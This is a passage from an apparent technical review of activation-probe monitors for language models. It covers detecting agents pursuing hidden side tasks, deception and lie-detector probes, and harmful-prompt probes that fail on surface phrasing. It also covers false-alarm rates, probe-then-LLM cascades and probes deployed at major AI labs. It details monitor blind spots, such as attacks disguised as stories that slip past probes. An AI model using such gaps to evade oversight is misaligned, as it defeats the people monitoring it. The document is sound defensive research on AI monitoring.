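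The other two probes read many tokens. The covariance probe concatenates the six layers at each token, compresses the result to a vector of 64 numbers, and classifies the text using the average of these vectors and how their entries vary together. The axial probe is a small transformer that applies attention across tokens and then across layers.

The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that used software tools. Some of the agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and used the difference between the two probe scores. The gap between probes was largest on Kimi K3.

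| Probe on Kimi K3 | Tokens read | Weights and constants | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average | One | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| MLP average | One | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| Covariance | Many | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial | Many | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

Here, nonlinearity at one token added 0.05, and the wider probes added another 0.04. The number of weights cannot explain the second gain, since the covariance probe has only half as many as the MLPs. But that gain might come from combining the layers during training rather than from the extra tokens, because the two averages use probes fit to each layer separately.

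On the other larger models, all four probes were within 0.05 of each other. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked whether Kimi K3 differed because its chat format keeps the model's earlier reasoning. When they also kept Nemotron-3's earlier reasoning, the wider probes showed no advantage, so the cause remains unknown.

In this test, the wider probes read only the transcript's final user and assistant turns, which were the added question and its one-word answer. The language model had already gathered evidence about the agent's actions in response to that direct question, which helps a last-token probe. We can therefore learn little from the small gaps on most models about long answers where nobody has asked such a question.

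The closest independent test of reading the whole tensor did not include a probe that read one layer at one token for comparison. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, trained five detectors on answers from Llama-2-7B to questions about short passages, some of which did not contain the answer. Each tensor covered 32 layers and 96 tokens. An MLP on the average of all the activations had an AUROC of 0.744 on 5,000 test answers. A detector that averaged over tokens only and gave each layer its own score reached 0.807. The other three detectors, all transformers, scored between 0.829 and 0.858.

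All five detectors were nonlinear, so the differences between them must come from how they combined the activations, how large they were or how well they trained. The weakest detector averaged over all layers and tokens, which dilutes any local evidence, so comparing the others with it may make them look better than they are. A linear probe at one good location might have scored anywhere in this range. Another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, supplied the labels. Zeros again filled the end of short answers, and answer length might have been a useful clue because the right response to an unanswerable question was to decline.

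Training data can matter more than where a probe reads. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares 2,000 deception probes with different training data, layers, pooling methods and system prompts (the standing instructions given to the model). The system prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or pooling method. That share depends on which options the researchers tried, but a comparison of single-location and whole-tensor probes needs to use the same prompts and training texts for both.

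## Which errors would remain if the probe read everything?

A probe that reads every layer and every token can still learn the wrong thing from its training texts. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (Preiß, 2025) tests 130 versions of a detector that draws on many layers. The two selected versions beat earlier probes on average but did not generalize from one benchmark to another. Reading more layers and tokens cannot fix a training set in which phrasing gives away the label. It also may not help if a weighted sum is too simple to detect the property, or if the labels measure something other than what the user wants to detect.

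### Phrasing and trigger words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Their standard probe read the last layer at the last token and used a support vector machine, a relative of logistic regression that picks the boundary with the widest margin. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the malicious ones came from BeaverTails. The table shows the accuracy of three such probes on Gemma-3-4b, first on held-out prompts from the same sources and then on AdvBench, a dataset not used in training.

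| Layer | Same sources | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.2% | 24.0% |
| Middle | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| Last | 99.6% | 34.2% |

The 94.2% score at the first layer is a reason for caution, because the model has hardly begun to process the prompt there. Most of the original task must therefore be solvable from little more than the prompt's words and layout.

AdvBench contains only malicious prompts, so its column gives the share that the probe caught, and guessing would not necessarily score 50%. The last-layer probe caught 34.2% of AdvBench and flagged 15.4% of Dolly, a new set of harmless prompts, so it could still tell the two apart slightly. Other probes could not do even that. For example, when the malicious training prompts came from ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on Gemma-3-27b flagged only 1.2% of AdvBench but 10.2% of Dolly. One possible reason is that the probe had learned to tell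 questions from instructions, and AdvBench, like the harmless training set, consists of instructions.

Several controls suggest that the probes had learned surface patterns. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, and usually above 95%. A classifier can therefore score highly on such data without any access to the model, but this does not show that the probes used the same cues.

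In a more direct control, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts without changing their content, most of the false alarms disappeared. The table gives the share of prompts that the probes correctly passed as harmless.

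| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, paraphrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 24.4% | 82.7% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 96.0% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.4% | 99.8% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The cleaned prompts are a hard test because they are near-copies of prompts from the malicious dataset used in training, and some make little sense. The probes raise false alarms on them far more often than on Dolly. Even so, the recovery after paraphrasing is hard to explain unless the probes relied on the prompts' phrasing.

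Single words could also trigger false alarms. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The models can therefore recognise harmful requests, but they may compute whether a prompt is safe only when asked, so the last-token vector of the bare prompt may not contain that information.

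Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, but their evidence is too narrow to show this. They used at most 500 prompts from each dataset and paired one harmless source with one malicious source. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on about 69,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, which contains many prompts written to evade safeguards. Their probe on Gemma-3-27b caught 99% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench. The probes that Wang, Wei and colleagues trained on the same model caught 16.5% or none of them, depending on the training set.

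The two experiments also used different activations, since Oldfield and colleagues averaged theirs over all tokens at layer 40. Training data therefore may not explain the whole difference in results. The comparison does show that a linear probe can catch these prompts, but the probe had false alarm rates of 12.5% and 32.6% on two other datasets.

### Curved boundaries and interactions

Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried a small MLP on the same vectors, and it failed on the cleaned prompts as badly as the linear probes. The linear boundary was not the main problem there, but for some properties it must be.

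Suppose an activation's component $x$ along one direction is 0 for positive texts and either −2 or +2 for negative ones. Any threshold on $x$ leaves at least one negative group on the same side as the positives. A probe that can square $x$ separates the two classes with the score $1 - x^2$, which is 1 for positive texts and −3 for negative ones.

Squared terms can also capture interactions between components. In the example of the speaker who affirms or denies a claim, the components $x$ and $y$ are each +1 or −1, and the speaker is right when they match. The square $(x+y)^2$ is 4 when they match and 0 when they differ, so it separates the two cases, which no weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ can do.

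A quadratic probe adds a weight for every pair of entries:

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i h_i + \sum_{i \le j} W_{ij} h_i h_j$$

With 4,096 entries, there are about 8.4 million pairs, including squares. Oldfield and colleagues avoid most of these weights by learning $R$ directions $u_r$ and squaring the activation's component along each:

$$s = b + w \cdot h + \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r (u_r \cdot h)^2$$

With $R = 64$, this adds about 262,000 weights. The full probe also has third, fourth and fifth powers. Training fits the linear part first, freezes it, and then adds one power at a time, so each step can only refine the previous step's score.

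All their probes read the same vector, an average over tokens at one layer. The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts in WildGuardMix. The validation prompts come from the same file as the training prompts, and the test prompts come from a separate file.

| Model | Linear, validation | Linear, test | MLP, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
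| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.77 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

On the test prompts, the polynomial probe beats the linear one by 0.04 to 1.35 points. The linear probe scores 10 to 12 points lower on test than on validation, and the polynomial probe drops about as much. Switching from one file to another within a single dataset therefore lowers the score roughly ten times as much as using a flat boundary does.

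Some categories improved by more than the average. On Gemma, the polynomial probe was almost 10 points more accurate for prompts about individuals' private information and for prompts about social stereotypes. These are the best of several categories, and each contains only part of a test set of about 1,700 prompts, so some of the gain may be luck. On ToxicChat, a dataset of user requests from another source, the false alarm rate fell from 12.5% to 8.0% while the share of toxic prompts caught rose from 78.7% to 82.2%.

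*MedProb* (2026) compares logistic regression with a small MLP for answering medical questions from the activations of vision-language models, which process images as well as text, and finds little difference. With the MLP, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 81.6% in one model and fell from 81.3% to 80.9% in another. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports higher accuracy from nonlinear probes, but both kinds of probe gave the same ranking of models and the same rise and fall in accuracy across layers.

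The advantage over a linear probe is much larger when the label is defined by how two features combine. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) embedded two independent ±1 features in 64 dimensions and trained probes to predict whether they matched. A linear probe was 50.1% accurate and a quadratic one 100%. They then probed three small Pythia models for whether a subject and a verb agree in number. They trained 30 linear probes, applied each to both words, and fitted a classifier to the 60 scores.

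| Classifier on the 60 scores | AUROC in the three models |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.73 to 0.76 |
| All pairwise products | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| Linear plus one product of two weighted sums | 0.90 to 0.96 |

The classifier with all pairwise products scored at least 0.995 on its training data, so it overfitted. One product was enough, because detecting agreement only requires comparing two features.

Lee and Kondor took the subject and the verb from different sentences to rule out other clues, so the model never processed the two together and could not have computed whether they agreed. In ordinary text it might compute this, and a linear probe at the verb might then be enough. Their result shows that a linear probe cannot make the comparison when the model has not, but it does not show how often models fail to make it.

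The same study includes an example closer to monitoring, which is detecting when a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A linear classifier given one score for the request's risk and one for refusal reached an AUROC of 0.906. Adding the product of the two scores raised it to 0.976. The linear classifier would have scored only 0.5 if all four combinations of risk and refusal had been equally common, so some were probably much rarer than others.

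### What the labels stand for

A more flexible probe can also learn labels unrelated to what the model represents, as the control task with random word labels showed. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as real-task accuracy minus control-task accuracy. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) proposes subtracting the linear probe's selectivity from the nonlinear probe's. For Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes, the result is −21.5, which suggests that the MLP used its extra capacity to memorise words.

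Selectivity can change which layer looks better. In ELMo, Hewitt and Liang's linear probes labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately at the first layer than at the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher at the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's advantage in accuracy may arise only because word identity is easier to read there. Cutting an MLP probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

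The control score depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that assigning each word a random label creates a fairly trivial task that doesn't resemble language.

Control tasks are also hard to apply to detectors that score whole texts. Hewitt and Liang's random labels for words carry over to the test set because the same words recur there, but whole texts rarely recur. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) describes a control that gave each question a random answer letter, but this control, like the shuffled-label check, mainly detects leaks between training and test data. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task would assign random labels to something that recurs across texts,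 such as the topic.

A probe can pass any of these random-label controls and still have learned the wrong property, because random labels don't correspond to any property. Consider a probe trained on simple true and false statements. The true ones are also more probable as text, more widely believed and more like what a helpful assistant would say. A direction that tracks any of these properties would separate the training examples. The probe may then score a popular misconception as true, because the training set doesn't separate truth from popularity.

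von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests in which truth and its usual companions disagree. They applied eight linear probes from earlier work to three models.

| Rival property | How the test separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier questions in the prompt have wrong answers, and a scoring rule rewards them, so the model expects another wrong answer |
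| A persona's belief | The model plays a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so |
| Following instructions | The prompt asks for square brackets; the right answer is in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets |

All eight probes failed at least one test. Many also failed on answers models gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, particularly when the true and false answers followed the same character description. In the original data, such a description came before every false answer and no true ones, so a probe could score well by recognising the description.

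von Klinski and colleagues then trained another linear probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which an answer conflicts with the instructions. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best overall. The same researchers designed the training set and the tests, and the added examples resemble the bracket test, so other teams should check how far the result extends. Still, the new probe was as linear as those that failed, so for these errors linearity was not the obstacle.

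A probe score below chance is poor evidence that the model no longer represents the correct answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when a model always answers truthfully in the training contexts, a probe cannot distinguish the correct answer from the answer the context prescribes. When the model had to deceive, probes trained this way still read the correct answer at middle layers, but their scores reversed at later layers.

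Studies differ on how well truth probes handle rewording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that true and false statements become harder to separate when only their presentation changes, across several models and probing methods. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements still worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though often less well with "or". These results are compatible because joining statements leaves most of their wording intact.

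Sometimes the probe and the test set follow different rules for what counts as harmful, and reading more layers and tokens cannot settle which rule is right. Oldfield and colleagues' probes flagged some prompts that the test sets label harmless, such as "Show me some bikini wallpapers". Such disagreements help to explain why only a third of the linear probe's flags on ToxicChat were correct by that dataset's labels.

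### Changing one thing at a time

When a probe works on familiar texts but fails on new ones, a researcher can look for the cause by changing one part of the setup and keeping the test texts fixed. The researcher needs to tune the penalty and training settings separately for each version, because a badly fitted probe can make any alternative look good.

| Change | Keep | If the new score is clearly better | If it is not |
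|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The fitted probe | The scores shifted but kept their order | The probe ranks the new texts badly |
| Training texts | Location, linear form | The vector contains a linear signal that the old texts did not isolate | The vector may lack a linear signal, or the new training set may be poor |
| Linear to polynomial or MLP | Location, training texts | The vector contains the property in a nonlinear form | Nonlinearity alone is not the cause, or there is too little data to learn it |
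| Layer, token or pooling | Linear form, training texts | The old vector lacked evidence that is linearly readable elsewhere | The tested locations offer no better linear signal for this training set |
| Location and form together | Training texts | The probe has to compare evidence from several places | The data or the labels are the likelier cause |

The threshold comes first because it is the easiest to check. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes truth probes trained on plain text and applied to text in a chat format. These probes separated true from false almost as well as probes trained on the chat format, but all their scores had shifted, so such a probe needs only a new threshold.

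Changing the training texts requires more care, because a probe retrained and tested on the new source may learn only that source's shortcuts. A better test is to train on several sources and evaluate on another that was held out. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends reporting results for both the original direction, applied unchanged, and the retrained probe. If only the retrained probe works, the information is there but the original direction does not capture it.

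*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compares two function classes, linear probes and MLPs, to examine whether CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, keeps a caption's spatial relation, such as "left of", at the caption's end token. At the last layer, replacing the linear probe with an MLP raised the score for spatial relations only from 0.066 to 0.086. A linear probe given only which words the caption contained scored 0.359. Together with results from probes at the word that names the relation, this suggests that the end token has lost the relation rather than encoding it nonlinearly. An MLP's failure cannot prove this, since another nonlinear probe or more data might succeed.

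The table needs its last row because changing one thing at a time can miss a joint cause. In the "exactly one" example, a probe has to be nonlinear and also read both activations.

None of these changes shows which property the probe has learned. Finding out requires testing it on texts that have the intended property but not the one it may have learned instead, or the reverse. Examples are true statements that few people believe and harmless requests phrased like attacks. If the scores follow the unintended property, the training set needs examples of the same kind.

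Wang, Wei and colleagues completed part of this procedure for the malicious-prompt probes. They changed the layer and the function class, and the probes kept failing, but they did not try other tokens or a broad training set. The most informative missing experiment would be to train their last-token probe for Gemma-3-27b on WildGuardMix and test it on HarmBench. If it caught nearly all the attacks at a similar false alarm rate, the narrow training data would explain the original failures. If it still missed most attacks, a second probe that differed only in averaging over tokens would show whether reading only the last token was the problem.

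## What do the limits mean for a monitor in use?

A monitor in use scores every conversation, and almost all of them are harmless. A probe that does well on a balanced test set can therefore produce mostly false alarms. Pooling over tokens does not remove this problem, so a probe's usefulness depends on what happens after it flags a conversation.

### Why a good AUROC can make a poor alarm

At a false positive rate of 1%, the 43% of high-stakes texts that McKenzie and colleagues caught with their best pooled probe compares with 55% for the best language model they tried as a monitor. Suppose a monitor with the probe's error rates screens a million conversations, 100 of which are real cases. It flags

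$$0.43 \times 100 = 43 \text{ real cases} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.01 \times 999{,}900 \approx 10{,}000 \text{ harmless conversations.}$$

The monitor misses 57 real cases, and only about one alarm in 230 is correct. If it caught 55% of real cases, as the language model does, about one alarm in 180 would be correct. That is hardly better, because the number of false alarms would stay the same.

The share of alarms that are correct is called precision. If a fraction $\pi$ of conversations are real cases, then

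$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Half the texts in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets were high-stakes, and at $\pi = 0.5$ the same probe has a precision of 98%. At one case in 10,000 it is 0.4%. AUROC is the same in both settings, since it does not depend on $\pi$.

The probe would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 23,000 for half of its alarms to be correct while it still catches 43 cases. The test sets contain only about 3,200 low-stakes texts, too few to set a threshold for that rate.

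A good alarm also needs a higher AUROC than it might seem. If the scores of both classes are bell-shaped with equal spread, the attention probe's average AUROC of 0.916 on the test sets implies a true positive rate of about 35% at a 1% false positive rate, so the measured 43% is not surprising. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate would take an AUROC of about 0.995, and catching 90 of the 100 cases with no more than 90 false alarms would take about 0.9998.

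Real traffic is probably harder to classify than these test sets. McKenzie and colleagues discarded texts that GPT-4o had rated in the middle of its scale or labelled with low confidence, but a monitor has to score ambiguous texts too. Single words also cause some false alarms. When a user asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit, the attention probe classified the question as high-stakes, but it no longer did so when the researchers removed "emergency".

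An average false positive rate can also hide who gets the false alarms. The rolling-window attention probe that Kramár and colleagues selected to detect cyberattack requests flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of legitimate short questions about security and 11.5% of legitimate longer conversations about it, though the last figure seems to rest on only 61 conversations. Someone who works in computer security would trigger this monitor roughly ten times as often as other users.

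Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. In their main results, Kramár and colleagues gave the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate, compared with fifty times in an earlier version. With the higher weight, the same probe design flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts but missed 16.7% of short attacks, up from 8.6% in the main results.

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models they tested could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. If an alarm only triggers another check, 10,000 false alarms in a million conversations may be acceptable. Even a false positive rate of 20% to 40% might be tolerable, and at those rates their probes caught many more of the real cases. The resources needed for the next check then matter more than the probe's precision.

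### Compute and memory

Scoring one vector takes $D$ multiplications and about as many additions, so a probe uses about $2D$ operations per token to read one layer and $2LD$ to read all $L$ layers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, based on the dimensions they assume for it. The table uses the same dimensions and two bytes per number.

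| Activations read | Operations, 1,000 tokens | Memory to keep them, 1,000 tokens | Memory to keep them, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | 8,192 | 8 KB | 8 KB |
| One layer, every token | 8.2 million | 8.2 MB | 8.2 GB |
| Every layer, every token | 377 million | 377 MB | 377 GB |

Saving computation is a poor reason to read only one vector. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model takes 54 billion operations per token, and the all-layer probe adds less than 0.001% to that. The addition would still be negligible if the true dimensions were twice as large. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs some 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the all-layer probe.

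Saving memory is a weak reason to read only one token, because a linear probe can score each activation as the model produces it and then discard it. A mean probe stores only the sum of the scores and the number of tokens, and a max probe stores only the highest score so far. In use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token averages from training with a running average, which requires storing only one number.

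An attention probe seems to need the whole sequence, because each token's weight depends on all the others. Kramár and colleagues point out that it can be updated one token at a time. Let $Z_n$ be the sum of $e^{q \cdot h_t}$ over the first $n$ tokens and $A_n$ the probe's output at that point. When the next token arrives,

$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{q \cdot h_{n+1}}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \frac{e^{q \cdot h_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}\,\big(v \cdot h_{n+1} - A_n\big).$$

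If $Z_n = 3$ and $A_n = 2$, a new token with $e^{q \cdot h} = 1$ and $v \cdot h = 6$ moves the output to $2 + \tfrac14(6 - 2) = 3$. The probe stores two numbers per attention head, however long the text is.

A last-token probe doesn't need to store activations, but it gives no score until the text ends. A probe that scores every token lets a monitor stop a harmful response partway through. Only detectors that compare activations with one another, such as the transformer ACT-ViT, need to hold many activations at once.

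Memory does become a constraint in training, because researchers often reuse the same activations many times. For 10,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each, one vector per text takes up 82 MB, one layer's activations at every token take up 82 GB, and all layers' activations take up 3.8 TB. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk for single-layer probes, which let them try new designs quickly on small machines. Cunningham and colleagues recommend running the language model again during training instead. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference in recommendations to the number of layers used.

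### A probe first, then a language model

Since a probe is cheap and a language model is usually more accurate, developers can combine them in a cascade. The probe scores everything and settles the clear cases, and the language model judges the uncertain ones. With a probe score $s$ and two thresholds, the rule is:

| Probe score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| $s \le \tau_1$ | Harmless |
| $\tau_1 < s < \tau_2$ | The language model decides |
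| $s \ge \tau_2$ | Harmful |

Kramár and colleagues choose the thresholds by starting with the language model judging every text in a labelled set. They then hand texts over to the probe one at a time, taking either the lowest-scoring text left, which the probe labels harmless, or the highest-scoring, which it labels harmful. Each handover saves one call to the language model and changes the total error, sometimes lowering it because the probe is right where the language model is wrong. Choosing the handover that adds the least error each time, from either end, gives the lowest error for each number of language model calls.

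A developer could also switch at random between two pairs of thresholds to reach a budget that neither pair meets exactly. But an attacker could then resend a request until the more lenient pair let it through. Kramár and colleagues show that the cascade with the lowest error never needs this randomness.

On the test data, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same task, had 2.04%. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The cascade can have a lower error than either one alone because the two make different mistakes. Flash flagged 14.1% of the legitimate short security questions, about twice the probe's 6.7%, but the probe missed 42.5% of attacks disguised as stories, compared with 20.7% for Flash.

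The confidence intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best cascade by trying thresholds on the test data, which favours it slightly. The result is better evidence that the cascade matches Flash cheaply than that it beats Flash. It is also unclear how many prompts the best cascade passes on, since the main text gives 8% and an appendix about 3%. The two figures may describe different cascades, or the 8% may be shorter prompts than average, which could bring the cost down to a fiftieth of using Flash alone.

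Cunningham and colleagues' results show where the savings come from. Their earlier cascade used two language models. The first was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second model costs 1 per conversation, the cascade costs

$$\tfrac13 + 0.10 \approx 0.43,$$

and the first stage accounts for 77% of that because it reads everything. When they put a linear probe first, it passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The cost fell to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction they report. With a probe in front, the cost of a cascade is essentially the share of traffic it passes on.

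McKenzie and colleagues sent the texts with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, this cascade matched the language model alone while using it on only 40% of texts. Even a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, which alone did worse than the probe, improved the result when combined with it. No cascade beat their strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Choosing texts near the median also depends on having balanced test sets. When real cases are one in 10,000, the text with the median score is an ordinary harmless one, so it is better to send the highest-scoring texts to the language model. Cunningham and colleagues' cascade does this by passing on every exchange that scores above a threshold.

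A cascade reduces the earlier base-rate problem. Suppose the probe sends 55,000 of the million conversations to the language model, including 90 of the 100 real cases. If the language model flags 90% of the real cases it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, it raises 81 correct alarms and about 550 false ones. About one alarm in eight is then correct, compared with one in 230 for the probe alone. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because the harmless conversations that the probe wrongly flags are likely to be harder for the language model too.

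The ten cases that the probe let through never reach the second stage. A cascade corrects a probe's errors only when the probe is uncertain, and a probe can be confidently wrong. A last-token probe that never received the evidence, or a mean probe that diluted it, may score a harmful text like a harmless one. Reading more tokens or layers in the first stage is therefore most valuable if it helps the probe catch harmful cases that it would otherwise score as clearly harmless.

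Labelled examples from live traffic would also help. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes considerably by adding only 32 labelled texts, half of them high-stakes, from the sources they were testing on. But if only one conversation in 10,000 is a real case, finding 16 real cases by random sampling would mean labelling about 160,000 conversations. Finding them among the conversations that a probe flags would take much less labelling, but those conversations include none of the kinds of case that the probe always misses.

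### Probes in service in 2026

Google DeepMind's misuse probes run in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues do not say which of their designs these probes follow, or which layers and tokens they read. In their experiments, the probes read every token of the prompt, but none of the response, at a layer halfway through the model.

Anthropic tested its cascade on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025. It used a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system scores traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues report that the cascade flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or 500 in a million. If 100 of those million queries were real attacks, at least 400 of the flagged queries would be mistakes. The probe scored exchanges as the model wrote its responses. The experiments that favoured reading all layers used an earlier model, Claude Sonnet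 4, and the description of the later system does not specify which layers its probe reads.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a language-model reviewer. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* (2026), OpenAI designed these probes to catch as many potential problems as possible, even if that meant some false alarms. For its most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and internal use of its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI skips the probes and uses the reviewer directly. Neither NDTV Profit nor Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports which layers or tokens the probes read.

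OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. Diario TI explains that the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment. Such a sample can reveal a type of failure that the probes miss often, but it is weak protection against rare ones. If the probes miss ten cases, the chance that a 5% sample contains at least one of them is

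$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$
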